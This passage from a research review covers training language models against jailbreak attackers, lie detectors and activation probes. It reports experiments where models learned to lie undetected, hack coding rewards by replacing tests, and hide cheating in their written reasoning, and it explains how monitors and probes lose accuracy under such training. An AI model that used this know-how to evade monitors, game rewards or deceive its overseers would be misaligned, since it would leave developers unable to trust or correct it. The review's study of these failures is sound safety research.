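where A is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how far the answer fulfils the harmful request, and H is a similar rating of how helpful the answer is to a harmless one. The second term penalizes a defender that refuses everything.

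The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender on fixed sets of prompts that were not part of its training.

| Test | Before training | Trained against a 7B attacker | Trained against a 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| Harmful answers, DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
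| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender refused about 11% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from less than 1%. These figures come from single runs. In a later comparison with three runs per setting, switching sides after every step instead of every ten made no clear difference. Starting with an untrained attacker raised the average rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, although the results varied widely between runs.

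Both sides' rewards fluctuated before levelling off at around 500 steps, so in one sense the contest settled. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the version of the defender from when the attacker's success began to level off, because they thought further training might only fit the defender more closely to one attacker.

### New attackers against a finished defender

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test their finished defender against a freshly trained attacker. Liu and colleagues tested theirs against three existing automated attacks that adapt to their target. Self-play reduced the attacks' success by an average of 31%, but the strongest, which spreads a request over several turns, still succeeded on 62% to 80% of requests, depending on the model.

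Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, got better results at Meta by updating a separate attacker and defender at the same time. Three adaptive attacks succeeded 45% to 62% of the time against the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Against the trained defender, two succeeded at most 10% of the time, but the third still succeeded 25.3% of the time. This third attack had full access to the model and produced text unlike the readable prompts used in training.

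Paulus and colleagues also give each player a KL penalty with weight β, which changes what an equilibrium can promise. For any given prompt, the best policy under such a penalty is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model, R is the reward and y is a possible answer. With β = 0.1, the value they used, an unsafe answer that earns 1 less than a safe one has its odds reduced by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This is a large reduction, but the odds never reach zero, so even a perfectly trained defender could give an unsafe answer occasionally.

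Averaging the models' weights reduced harmful answers more than training the attacker did. Paulus and colleagues generated the training examples with running averages of both models' weights instead of the latest weights. The defender gave harmful answers to 8.5% of WildJailbreak attacks with this method and to 49.5% without it. Keeping the attacker fixed raised the figure only to 16.6%. Averaging also reduces the circling in the xy game, but that doesn't prove it will work for deep networks.

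*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of a contest that looks settled when judged only by the attackers trained in it. The study tested saved attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other. When both came from the same round, attacks succeeded 1.6% to 3.4% of the time, with no sign of a cycle. But five automated attacks not used in training succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender 10% to 43% of the time. A multi-turn attack with ten tries per request succeeded on 79.1% of requests, compared with 94.9% before training. The defender had improved against all of these attacks, but its training partner's low success rate was a poor guide to how well it would withstand them.

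### Forgetting old attacks

Yu and colleagues also propose a measure of forgetting. They take the attacks that succeeded against the defender at time t₀ and calculate how their success rate has changed by a later time t:

F(t₀, t) = average of [success rate at t − success rate at t₀].

A positive F counts as forgetting, but this definition can miss it. If an attack works 80% of the time, training reduces that to 5%, and the rate later returns to 80%, F is zero even though the defender has forgotten everything it learned about the attack. Comparing the current rate with the lowest rate since t₀ would catch this.

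Their cross-test is more informative, because it shows whether late defenders still resist early attackers. None of the attackers from earlier rounds succeeded more than 1.88% of the time against a later defender. Yu and colleagues credit a pool of old attacks that they mix into the defender's training. Each attack in the pool has a count of successes s and failures f, and an estimated threat of

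(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

A new entry starts with one success and an estimate of 2/3. The counts shrink by 10% each round, so older evidence matters less. The method then draws a random value from each estimate's probability distribution and replays the attacks with the highest values. This favours attacks that are dangerous or that the defender has rarely faced.

An attack leaves the pool once its estimate falls below 0.45 and its total count exceeds 2. With these settings, a new attack leaves after failing two rounds in a row. That saves computing power, but the defender could later become vulnerable to the attack again, and the attack would no longer be in the pool to reveal this.

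Kirchner and colleagues also guard against forgetting by training every verifier on solutions from all earlier provers. They measured robustness to new sneaky provers but did not report how well late verifiers detect errors in early provers' solutions. The main results from the Liu, Paulus and Bullwinkel teams also include no test of the final defender against saved earlier attackers. The low rates of harmful answers on fixed prompts make severe forgetting less likely, but they cannot rule it out for attacks that emerged during training.

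### Attackers that repeat themselves

A defender can only learn from the attacks it meets, and reinforcement learning tends to make an attacker repeat whatever works. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30%. When a defender learns to block the most common tactic, that tactic earns the attacker less reward, so training favours others.

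Co-training does not always keep the attacker's approaches varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a narrow set, and they think this may explain why the defender improved least on the unfamiliar DAN prompts. In a separate test against a fixed model, they rewarded the attacker for less predictable wording. The wording became more varied, but the approach mostly stayed the same, and attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%.

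Yu and colleagues instead reward the attacker for variety. They divide attacks into 120 types and give a larger reward for types that are rare in the pool. Near the end of training, the attacks covered 88% of the types, compared with 46% for MAGIC, an earlier co-training system. But entropy, which measures how evenly the attacks are spread across types, was almost the same, at 3.457 compared with 3.382 for MAGIC. This is like using about 32 types equally often instead of 29, so most of the added variety came from types that the attacker rarely used.

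An attacker can also get worse as training continues. Against four models it had not trained with, MAGIC's attacker succeeded 43.9% of the time after 150 steps but only 14.3% after 300, below the 33.5% success rate of an untrained attacker. Resisting such a weak attacker is little evidence that a defender is robust.

### When the defender is a small probe

Some text-based systems train a guard separately from the model it protects, as a developer would train a probe. *DARWIN* (2026) trains an external guardrail against an evolving pool of attacks and leaves the protected model unchanged. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026), a separate defence model reduced average attack success to 11.6%, compared with 19.9% for the best earlier method.

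A linear probe is far smaller than any of these guards, but it reads the results of the large model's computation, so it does not have to work out whether a statement is true or a request harmful. Kirchner and colleagues' failure with a very small verifier is therefore a less worrying sign for probes than size alone would suggest. However, an evader who can change the large model's computation can also change the probe's input.

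The probe also has no usable equivalent of refusing everything, the safe option that Liu and colleagues' proof relies on. It could flag everything, but an operator with a 1% limit on false positives could not accept that.

A developer can refit a probe quickly, whereas a text defender needs many steps of reinforcement learning. Replaying old attacks is harder when the monitored model is the evader, because stored activations describe an earlier version of the model, while an old text attack remains usable after the defender changes. The developer has to run the old transcripts through the current model again. Even then, the activations come from the model reading its past lies, and they may differ from those it would have while producing new ones.

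An evader under direct pressure may also learn faster than Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers, because it receives a gradient through the probe, while the provers received one reward for a whole solution. This might help explain why Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers became harder to exploit within five rounds, while the activation monitors that Bailey and colleagues retrained remained breakable for more than 70. However, the verifiers were also much larger than the monitors and had a different task, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

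In most of the text experiments, the developer can keep the defender and discard the attacker. But when a model learns to evade its own monitor, the evader is the model the developer wants to deploy. To test the final probe against a fresh evader, the developer would have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and train it again with the probe held fixed, which could take as much compute as the original training.

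## Using a detector's verdict as reward or label, 2024–2026

A developer can use a probe's verdict as a reward or label in training, without passing gradients through the probe. This has produced some models that lie less than before, and others that lie in nine out of ten responses while the probe rarely flags them.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried a mild version. They started from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Such networks often favour flattery. Papadatos and Freedman fitted a linear probe for sycophancy to the reward model's activations and subtracted its score S from the reward R:

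R̂ = R − λS

They set λ so that differences in the probe's score counted about three quarters as much as differences in the original reward. A separate language model then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and they selected the comment with the highest corrected reward for each poem. Selecting from more comments made the feedback depend less on whether the user had claimed to like the poem, whereas with the original reward it made the feedback depend more on that claim.

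The pressure to evade was weak here because picking the best of 32 responses can make a given response at most 32 times as likely, and it doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the comments. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, and it can increase a response's probability by more than a factor of 32.

### A lie detector that decides who checks the answer

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a way a developer might save money on labelling. Cheap labellers compare pairs of responses, but they prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice the lie. A lie detector flags suspicious responses, and only those go to expensive labellers, who do notice lies.

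DolusChat, the dataset built to test this, contains 65,000 examples, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. In one example, the prompt for an entertainment app's assistant includes the information that a filtering fault exposed children to unsuitable content. The chief financial officer then asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

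The detector was a logistic regression on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, read at the last token. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest, with simulated labellers. An undetected lie earned +2, the truth +1 and a detected lie −1. The probability of preferring the truth was

P = e^(R_truth) / (e^(R_truth) + e^(R_lie)),

so an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time. A detected one still wins 12% of the time. The paper prints 5% for this, but the formula gives 12%, as does a follow-up, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*.

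Cundy and Gleave then compared two ways of learning from the labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the fixed pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The other method trains a reward model on the labels and then applies GRPO, sampling eight new responses to each prompt. Under GRPO, the model gets feedback on lies it generates itself, while under DPO it learns only from lies that someone else wrote.

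The difference was large. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Training method | Detector's TPR during labelling | Responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in 22% of its responses, often when the prompt said that outsiders were forcing the assistant to lie. With GRPO, the model switched abruptly from honesty to lying as the TPR fell. Cundy and Gleave place the switch at various points between 60% and 75% TPR, and below it the model lied more than 85% of the time. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic TPRs.

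The detector always read the activations of the *original* model. During labelling it scored the dataset's existing responses, and in tests after training it scored text written by the trained model. Changes to the trained model's weights could not alter the score of a given sentence, so the model could evade the detector only by changing what it wrote. The model trained against the 57% detector had learned to write lies, almost all of which scored below the threshold. Many still scored well above honest responses, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms.

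The KL penalty also mattered under GRPO. The reference model had been fine-tuned on the preferred responses and had not learned to lie much. With a TPR of about 68%, the share of lies fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave increased the penalty's weight β. Below β = 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies, and at the lowest values of β the responses became formulaic. With a TPR of about 91%, β made much less difference, and under DPO it made no significant difference. Cundy and Gleave doubt that frontier developers can rely on a strong penalty, because developers are training reasoning models with ever lower values of β.

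One result suggests that a more accurate reward model could make evasion worse. When Cundy and Gleave replaced the reward model with one trained on the true reward values, GRPO needed a detector with a higher true positive rate to produce an honest model. A more accurate reward model better predicts which lies the detector will miss, and the model in training learns this from its rewards.

### What a lie is worth

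Suppose the detector catches a share t of all lies. The average lie then earns

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t,

while the truth always earns 1. Honesty pays better on average once t exceeds one third, so a very poor detector might seem sufficient. At a TPR of 57% the average lie earns only 0.29, yet the GRPO model lied 93% of the time.

This is because 2 − 3t describes the lies in the dataset, and the trained model may tell different ones. A model that tells only undetected lies earns 2 per response, whatever the TPR on the dataset. Its reward depends on the detection rate for the lies it currently tells, which training can lower.

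Improving the detector from 57% to 95% therefore does not remove the reward for undetected lies. It makes them harder to discover. As a rough illustration, suppose that a model initially lies in 20% of its responses and that the detector's misses are random. The chance that a group of eight responses includes at least one undetected lie is

1 − (1 − 0.2(1 − t))⁸,

which is about 51% at a TPR of 57% and 8% at 95%. The reward model also sees fewer undetected lies at the higher TPR, so it has less opportunity to learn that they pay.

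The KL penalty enters through the quantity that training tries to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the trained model's distribution over responses and π_ref is the reference model's. The best possible π has the same form as in the text-based safety games. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) writes it as

π*(y) = (1/Z) · π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β),

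with a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

As in those games, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 but only 2.7 at β = 1. If a reference model tells the truth 80% of the time and a detector catches 90% of its lies, undetected lies make up 2% of its responses. At the optimum for β = 1, that share rises to 6%, and truthful responses make up 91%. At the optimum for β = 0.1, undetected lies make up 99.8% of responses, and the detector would have to catch more than 99.98% of lies for the truth to be more likely than an undetected lie.

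This calculation is idealized and was not fitted to the experiments. Cundy and Gleave used β = 0.1 by default. At a TPR of 95%, the formula predicts that their model would lie in nearly every response, but it lied in only 8%. The formula assumes a reward model that reproduces the values +2, +1 and −1 exactly, but even the version trained on the true values recognized only about 35% of undetected lies at a TPR of 88%. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that GRPO and similar methods only approximate this objective.

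The model may have stayed honest partly because the reward model was inaccurate and the optimization incomplete. If so, a better reward model or a longer run could bring its behavior closer to the formula's prediction.

### Why no gradient passes through the probe

So far the detector has read a fixed model. A developer could instead run the detector on a model during training and subtract the detector's score from the reward. In principle, the model could then lower the penalty by changing its activations, but the mathematics of reinforcement learning limits how it can learn to do so.

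Let the reward for a response y be r(y) = R(y) − λs(y), where s is the probe's score and λ the weight of the penalty. A model with weights θ produces y with probability π_θ(y), so its average reward is the sum of π_θ(y) r(y) over all responses. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, treat r(y) as a fixed number and differentiate only the probability:

∇ Σ π_θ(y) r(y) = Σ r(y) ∇π_θ(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π_θ(y) ].

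The last step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. The probe affects the result only through the number r(y), which scales how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a response. *Backprop-Q* (2018) notes that this kind of estimate needs only the reward function's output, and that the function doesn't have to be differentiable. GRPO replaces r(y) with an advantage relative to the group, but still sends no gradient into the probe.

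Treating r(y) as fixed leaves something out when the probe reads the current model, because s then depends on θ as well. The full gradient of the average reward would include a second term,

−λ E[ ∇_θ s(h_θ(y)) ],

where h_θ(y) stands for the activations. This term does pass through the probe. Direct pressure uses it, and policy-gradient methods omit it.

Some changes to the weights alter the activations but leave the probability of every response the same. The rotation of the residual stream that Elhage and colleagues describe is one example, and it could stop a frozen probe from working. Because these changes don't affect any probability, ∇log π has no component in their direction. The penalty therefore can't directly teach the model to write the same text with different activations, though it can teach the model to write different text.

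Reinforcement learning can still optimize quantities that have no usable gradient. If a lie gets past the probe for any reason, training makes that lie more likely, along with the internal states that produce it. This can happen even if such lies are rare. A run with 256 responses per step and 400 steps produces 102,400 responses, so a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about ten times. A commenter on interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) guesses that evasion learned through rewards might even work against more probes than evasion learned through gradients.

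The reply is correct about what can happen, but it does not refute the derivation. Evasion under a reward penalty has to start from responses that the model happens to produce, and these compete for probability with honest responses. Nanda argues that training generally favours whatever is easiest to learn. The probe therefore has to be very robust if the model can succeed only by breaking it, but if an honest alternative exists, breaking the probe only has to be harder than learning that alternative. On this view, a reward penalty is most likely to fail where honest behaviour is difficult or earns little reward.

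### Rewards from a frozen copy

A developer can stop a model from learning to evade a probe by changing its activations for a given text if the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, as Cundy and Gleave did for their labels. The probe's score for that text then doesn't depend on θ, so the second term of the gradient is zero rather than merely omitted.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses probe scores in the reward to train a model to produce fewer hallucinations (false factual claims). One probe finds factual claims in a response and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes, reading the activations of the original Gemma 3 12B, then score how well the model did. The reward is this score multiplied by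 the original model's ratings for legibility and staying on topic.

The trained system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction depends on having the probes at hand when the model runs:

- 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims to begin with.
- 35 points came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the text more accurate.
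- 13 points came from the retractions and corrections resolving the false claims themselves.

The system also picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The probes cost about $3,800 to run over 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, which had supplied the labels used to fit the probes.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had learned to score well on the probes instead of becoming more accurate. The trained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per response, against 63.6 before, so it had not simply become vaguer. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, though this comparison used a single run. The probes that raise the alarms also still worked on the trained model. Their alarms were correct 85% of the time, but they caught only 56% of the hallucinations.

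They conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe, and add that further optimization might change this. The task suits Nanda's argument well because a model that is unsure of a fact can always retract it, so an honest response with a decent reward is always easy to find.

### Penalties for cheating at code

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. Doing the task honestly is much harder in its main experiment, where Qwen3-4B, a small model, could initially solve about 20% of the programming problems it was trained on. The model earned 3 points for code that passed the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but a loophole let it replace the tests with its own. Without a monitor, all ten training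 runs ended in reward hacking.

Wong and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a monitor raised an alarm. One monitor was a probe trained on other kinds of data, with a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate. Another was a larger language model that read the code and acted as a judge. With either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking. The models trained with the probe penalty also solved slightly fewer problems than they had before training.

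Because the probe read the activations of the model being trained, Wong and colleagues could separate two kinds of evasion. They ran the probe on the trained model's responses twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. A low score on the original model's activations means the text gets past the probe. If the score is lower on the trained model's activations than on the original's, the representation has drifted. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned to hack through the text, and its representation drifted once hacking was common.

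| Use of the probe | Average drift in score | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, probe trained on other data | −0.24 | Most runs |
| Penalty, probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs, repeating those runs | 0.00 | No runs |
| Penalty, same probe, new runs with the data in a different order | −0.32 | Suppressed |
| Dropping flagged responses from training | None | Some runs, through the text |

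The scores run from 0 to 1, so these shifts are substantial. They contradict an earlier finding in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) that ordinary reward penalties do not cause this kind of evasion. They are still consistent with the gradient calculation, which allows for drift as a side effect of learning to write different text.

The penalty itself seems to contribute to the drift. Practising thousands of hacks may also change how a model represents them, but the last two rows of the table count against this as the full explanation. In the new runs, the representation drifted even though hacking did not break out, and when Wong and colleagues dropped flagged responses, hacking broke out without drift. The specially trained probe was tested on an easier mix of problems, so its success at suppressing hacking is not directly comparable with the first row.

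Both small and large penalties caused problems. Wong and colleagues measured the penalty's size relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Larger penalties went with less reward hacking (a correlation of −0.65) but somewhat more drift. Small penalties didn't help, because the model could incur them and keep hacking. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the normal weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers that scored well with the probe.

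Dropping flagged responses avoids this dilemma for probes because it only removes some responses from the training data and never rewards a low score as such. But a hack the probe misses still earns its full reward, so the method depends on the probe catching most of the hacks the model tries. With the language-model judge, dropping responses worked no better than a penalty.

### Penalties on visible reasoning

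Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of a plan to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used such a monitor to penalise a model during reinforcement learning. According to Cundy and Gleave, the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. The cheating can continue, so the penalty may leave the behaviour unchanged and make the written reasoning a less informative record of it.

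The policy gradient explains why reasoning is more exposed than activations. Written reasoning is part of the sampled text, so the probability of a whole response splits into two parts:

log π(reasoning, answer) = log π(reasoning) + log π(answer | reasoning).

A penalty on the reasoning acts directly on the first part. If the model reaches the same cheating answer after reasoning that looks more innocent, it keeps the reward for the answer and avoids the penalty. Activations have no such term, because the model doesn't sample them. A probe penalty can affect them only through side effects or by changing the text.

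The studies also differ in the developer's access to true labels. Baker and colleagues used them only to evaluate the result, while Cundy and Gleave assumed that some were available for training and that an expensive labeller would correct the lies the detector caught.

A model may learn to obscure its reasoning even when the monitor used to penalize it sees only the final output. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Drori and colleagues for this finding, but did not test it themselves because they trained their model to answer without written reasoning.

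### Conditions for an honest result

A penalty works better if honest work pays. Wong and colleagues calculate the incentives for a monitor with 90% accuracy and a penalty of 3. A hack earns 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it, so it earns 0.8 on average. If the model can solve 35% of the problems honestly, and the monitor wrongly penalizes a tenth of its attempts, honest work earns

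0.5 + 3 × 0.35 − 3 × 0.10 = 1.25.

On the same assumptions, a model that could solve only 20% of the problems would earn 0.8 from honest work, no more than from hacking, while one that could solve 49% would earn 1.67. Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems with easier ones, which raised the initial success rate from 20% to 49%. As expected, even without a monitor, the share of runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

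The calculation treats the monitor's errors as random, which real errors are not. To test how much this matters, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random. Simulated monitors with 90% and even 70% accuracy did as well as or better than the real probe and judge, although the real ones were at least as accurate before training. A model can learn nothing useful from random errors, but training will steer it towards a kind of hack that the monitor consistently misses.

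A detector's score on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it will work once a model is trained against it. Four language-model judges had similar accuracy before such training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. The judges' weaknesses were partly shared. When training cut one judge's accuracy by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second monitor of the same kind may therefore be a less independent check than a developer expects.

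Wong and colleagues combined several of these lessons in two other tasks. They lowered the alarm threshold, used easier problems, and either dropped the responses that the probe flagged or switched to a stronger judge. On medical questions where the user suggests a wrong diagnosis, the rate of harmful agreement fell by 22.4 percentage points with a probe and 23.2 with a judge, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. On biographies, where the model learned to invent details, hacking fell by 86.2 points with the judge but only 9 with the probe. The probe caught 68% of the false claims in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to hack.

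Lie detectors have the same weakness on unfamiliar data. In the follow-up to Cundy and Gleave's experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the labelling method to models with up to 405 billion parameters. They set a target of 0.15 for the KL divergence instead of fixing β, because a fixed β lets models of different sizes diverge by different amounts. With a true positive rate of 99%, the share of undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. But when they trained the detector on a different dataset from the one used in fine-tuning, keeping the true positive rate high could push the false positive rate to impractical levels. Refitting the probe to the trained models' activations left the rates of undetected lies about the same, so drift in the activations does not seem to explain the remaining lies.

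Even on familiar data, Cundy and Gleave's detector needed a false positive rate above 10% to catch more than 99% of the lies, so the expensive labellers would have had to check more than a tenth of the honest responses. A developer could skip this check and give every flagged response a reward of −1. But false alarms would then teach the model which honest wordings the detector flags, and therefore something about how to avoid it. In preliminary tests of this shortcut, lying increased again at true positive rates (TPRs) above 90%, mainly because of one run. The larger study found no such increase. At high TPRs, the shortcut produced about as few undetected lies as full checking, although results at lower TPRs varied widely between runs.

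## Training a model directly against frozen and updated probes, 2025–2026

Training a model directly against a probe, unlike using a reward penalty, can teach the model to write the same text with different activations. Researchers disagreed about whether it was riskier to freeze the probe during this training or to keep refitting it as the model changed.

### Toxicity with one probe and with ten

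In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) ran an early comparison on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. The model replied to abusive comments from online discussions, and a text classifier rated about 23% of its replies toxic. Wehner and Fritz fitted each linear probe to 500 replies, with the average activation at layer 20 as input and the classifier's ratings as labels.

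In the supervised version, the model learned to predict the text of toxic comments while frozen probes penalized its activations:

loss = prediction loss + λ · p(h)

Here p(h) is the probe's estimated probability that the text is toxic, and λ was 1. In the preference version, the model wrote five replies to each prompt. DPO then trained it to prefer the reply with the lowest probe score to the one with the highest, so the pressure to lower the probe score was only indirect.

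The last three columns of the table give AUROCs after training for the probes used in training, held-out probes, and fresh probes fitted to the finished model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, 1 or 10 probes | 35% | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | not used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
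| Preference, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The supervised penalty changed only three of the 100 test replies, which could easily be chance. It also left the model little room to improve, because the model was learning to produce toxic text at the same time. The training probes lost a little accuracy and the fresh probes lost none, so if the model did evade the probes, refitting them was enough to undo the evasion.

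Oddly, in preference training, labels from the text classifier damaged the probes more than labels from the probes themselves did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model on probe-based preferences encourages it to keep the distinction that the probe measures. Each result comes from a single run, so the evidence is tentative.

They also concluded that an ensemble is mostly unnecessary if the developer can refit a probe afterwards. The supervised runs support this, but refitting did not fully replace the ensemble in the preference runs, where a fresh probe reached 0.926 after training with one probe and 0.992 after training with ten.

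### Nanda's guess about refitting

Wehner and Fritz never refitted a probe during training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Neel Nanda guessed that refitting would be more dangerous than keeping the probe frozen. He argued that a new probe will probably still work on a model trained against a frozen one, but that refitting the probe every 100 steps or so seems likely to produce a model that no probe can easily read. He added that refitting would unfortunately also make training against a probe more effective.

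A commenter objected by distinguishing three outcomes:

- x: the model behaves better and its representations stay where they were.
- y: the representations shift, but a refitted probe can still read them.
- z: the representations shift and refitting no longer helps.

Nanda is willing to risk training against a probe at all, which suggests that he considers z unlikely. The commenter saw no reason why z should become likely once y has happened, since a model that has shifted in a way that a linear probe can follow might keep doing so. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

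The commenter is right that y doesn't have to lead to z, but refitting the probe makes both x and z more likely. With a frozen probe, training can settle at y because the penalty is gone and nothing rewards further change. With an updated probe, the next refit detects the property again and the penalty returns. For a linear probe, this continues until the average activations of the two classes are equal, as the theorem behind linear erasure implies, or until the model stops producing what the probe detects. Whether training reaches x or z should depend on which is easier.

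### Probes as the only training signal

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (September 2026) compared frozen and updated probes. They began with two models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which came without a safety mechanism, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose tendency to refuse they had removed with an existing tool. A probe then supplied the only training signal against harmful answers.

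They fitted the probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled answers. Every token took the label of the answer it belonged to. The probe gives each token a score z = w·h + b, which is positive if the token looks harmful. Each of up to 50 training steps then went as follows:

1. The model writes answers of up to 256 tokens to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
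2. The probe scores every token of these answers at layer 19.
3. Training passes the gradient of the loss back through the probe and updates a small adapter.
4. In the updated version, the researchers run the labelled BeaverTails answers through the changed model and refit the probe to the new activations, starting from its current weights.

The loss has two parts:

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL(p_base ‖ p_θ)

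The first part is a hinge loss. A token with a score of 2 contributes 3, a token with a score of 0 contributes 1, and a token with a score of −1 or less contributes nothing. This loss therefore pushes each token's activations in the direction opposite the probe's weights w until they are past the boundary by a margin.

The second part is a KL penalty for giving a low probability to what the original model would say. It applies only to ordinary, harmless conversations, so it preserves the model's general abilities without tying it to its original answers to harmful requests. Neither part specifies what a good answer to a harmful request looks like.

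The current model writes the answers in step 1, so it can reduce the hinge loss in two ways. It can keep writing harmful answers but with different activations, or it can change what it writes so that the probe does not score the answers as harmful.

### Frozen probes failed and updated probes changed behaviour

With frozen probes, the hinge loss fell to zero while the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 in every run. An automated judge assigns the score, which ranges from 0, for an answer with no harmful use, to 1. With updated probes, the score fell sharply.

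The table shows results for a single linear probe. The harmfulness scores are for 40 prompts not used in training. For each run, Libon and colleagues used a separate set of prompts to choose the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95% of its general ability.

| Probe during training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Fresh probe's AUROC, Mistral | Fresh probe's AUROC, Llama |
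|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch at each step | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Nanda's guess implies that fresh probes would do worse in the bottom two rows than in the frozen row. They did about equally well, and a difference of 0.01 is within sampling error for test sets of this size. He was right, though, that refitting makes the method more effective.

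The updated probes' weights rotated by up to about 90 degrees, so some of the final probes were nearly perpendicular to the original ones. When the probe was frozen, the activations of harmful and harmless answers moved in the same direction until both groups were on the harmless side of the probe's fixed boundary, although they were still separable from each other.

Libon and colleagues also tried nonlinear probes and sets of 16 probes that flag a token if any one of them fires. With probe updating, a set of 16 nonlinear probes did better than the single linear probe, reducing harmfulness to 0.01 on Mistral and 0.05 on Llama. Fresh linear probes still reached 0.85 and 0.87 on these models.

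The honesty experiment used Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering. The probes were trained on honest and deceptive replies that models had been instructed to give, and they read 16 layers instead of one. Training lasted up to 30 steps. Honesty was measured with MASK, a benchmark in which a model states its belief and is then pressured to say the opposite. The share of answers consistent with the model's stated belief rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.70 with sets of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with sets of linear ones. General ability stayed about the same.

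In one test, a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo, while a trained model replied that the fossil evidence was overwhelming. Fresh probes separated honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

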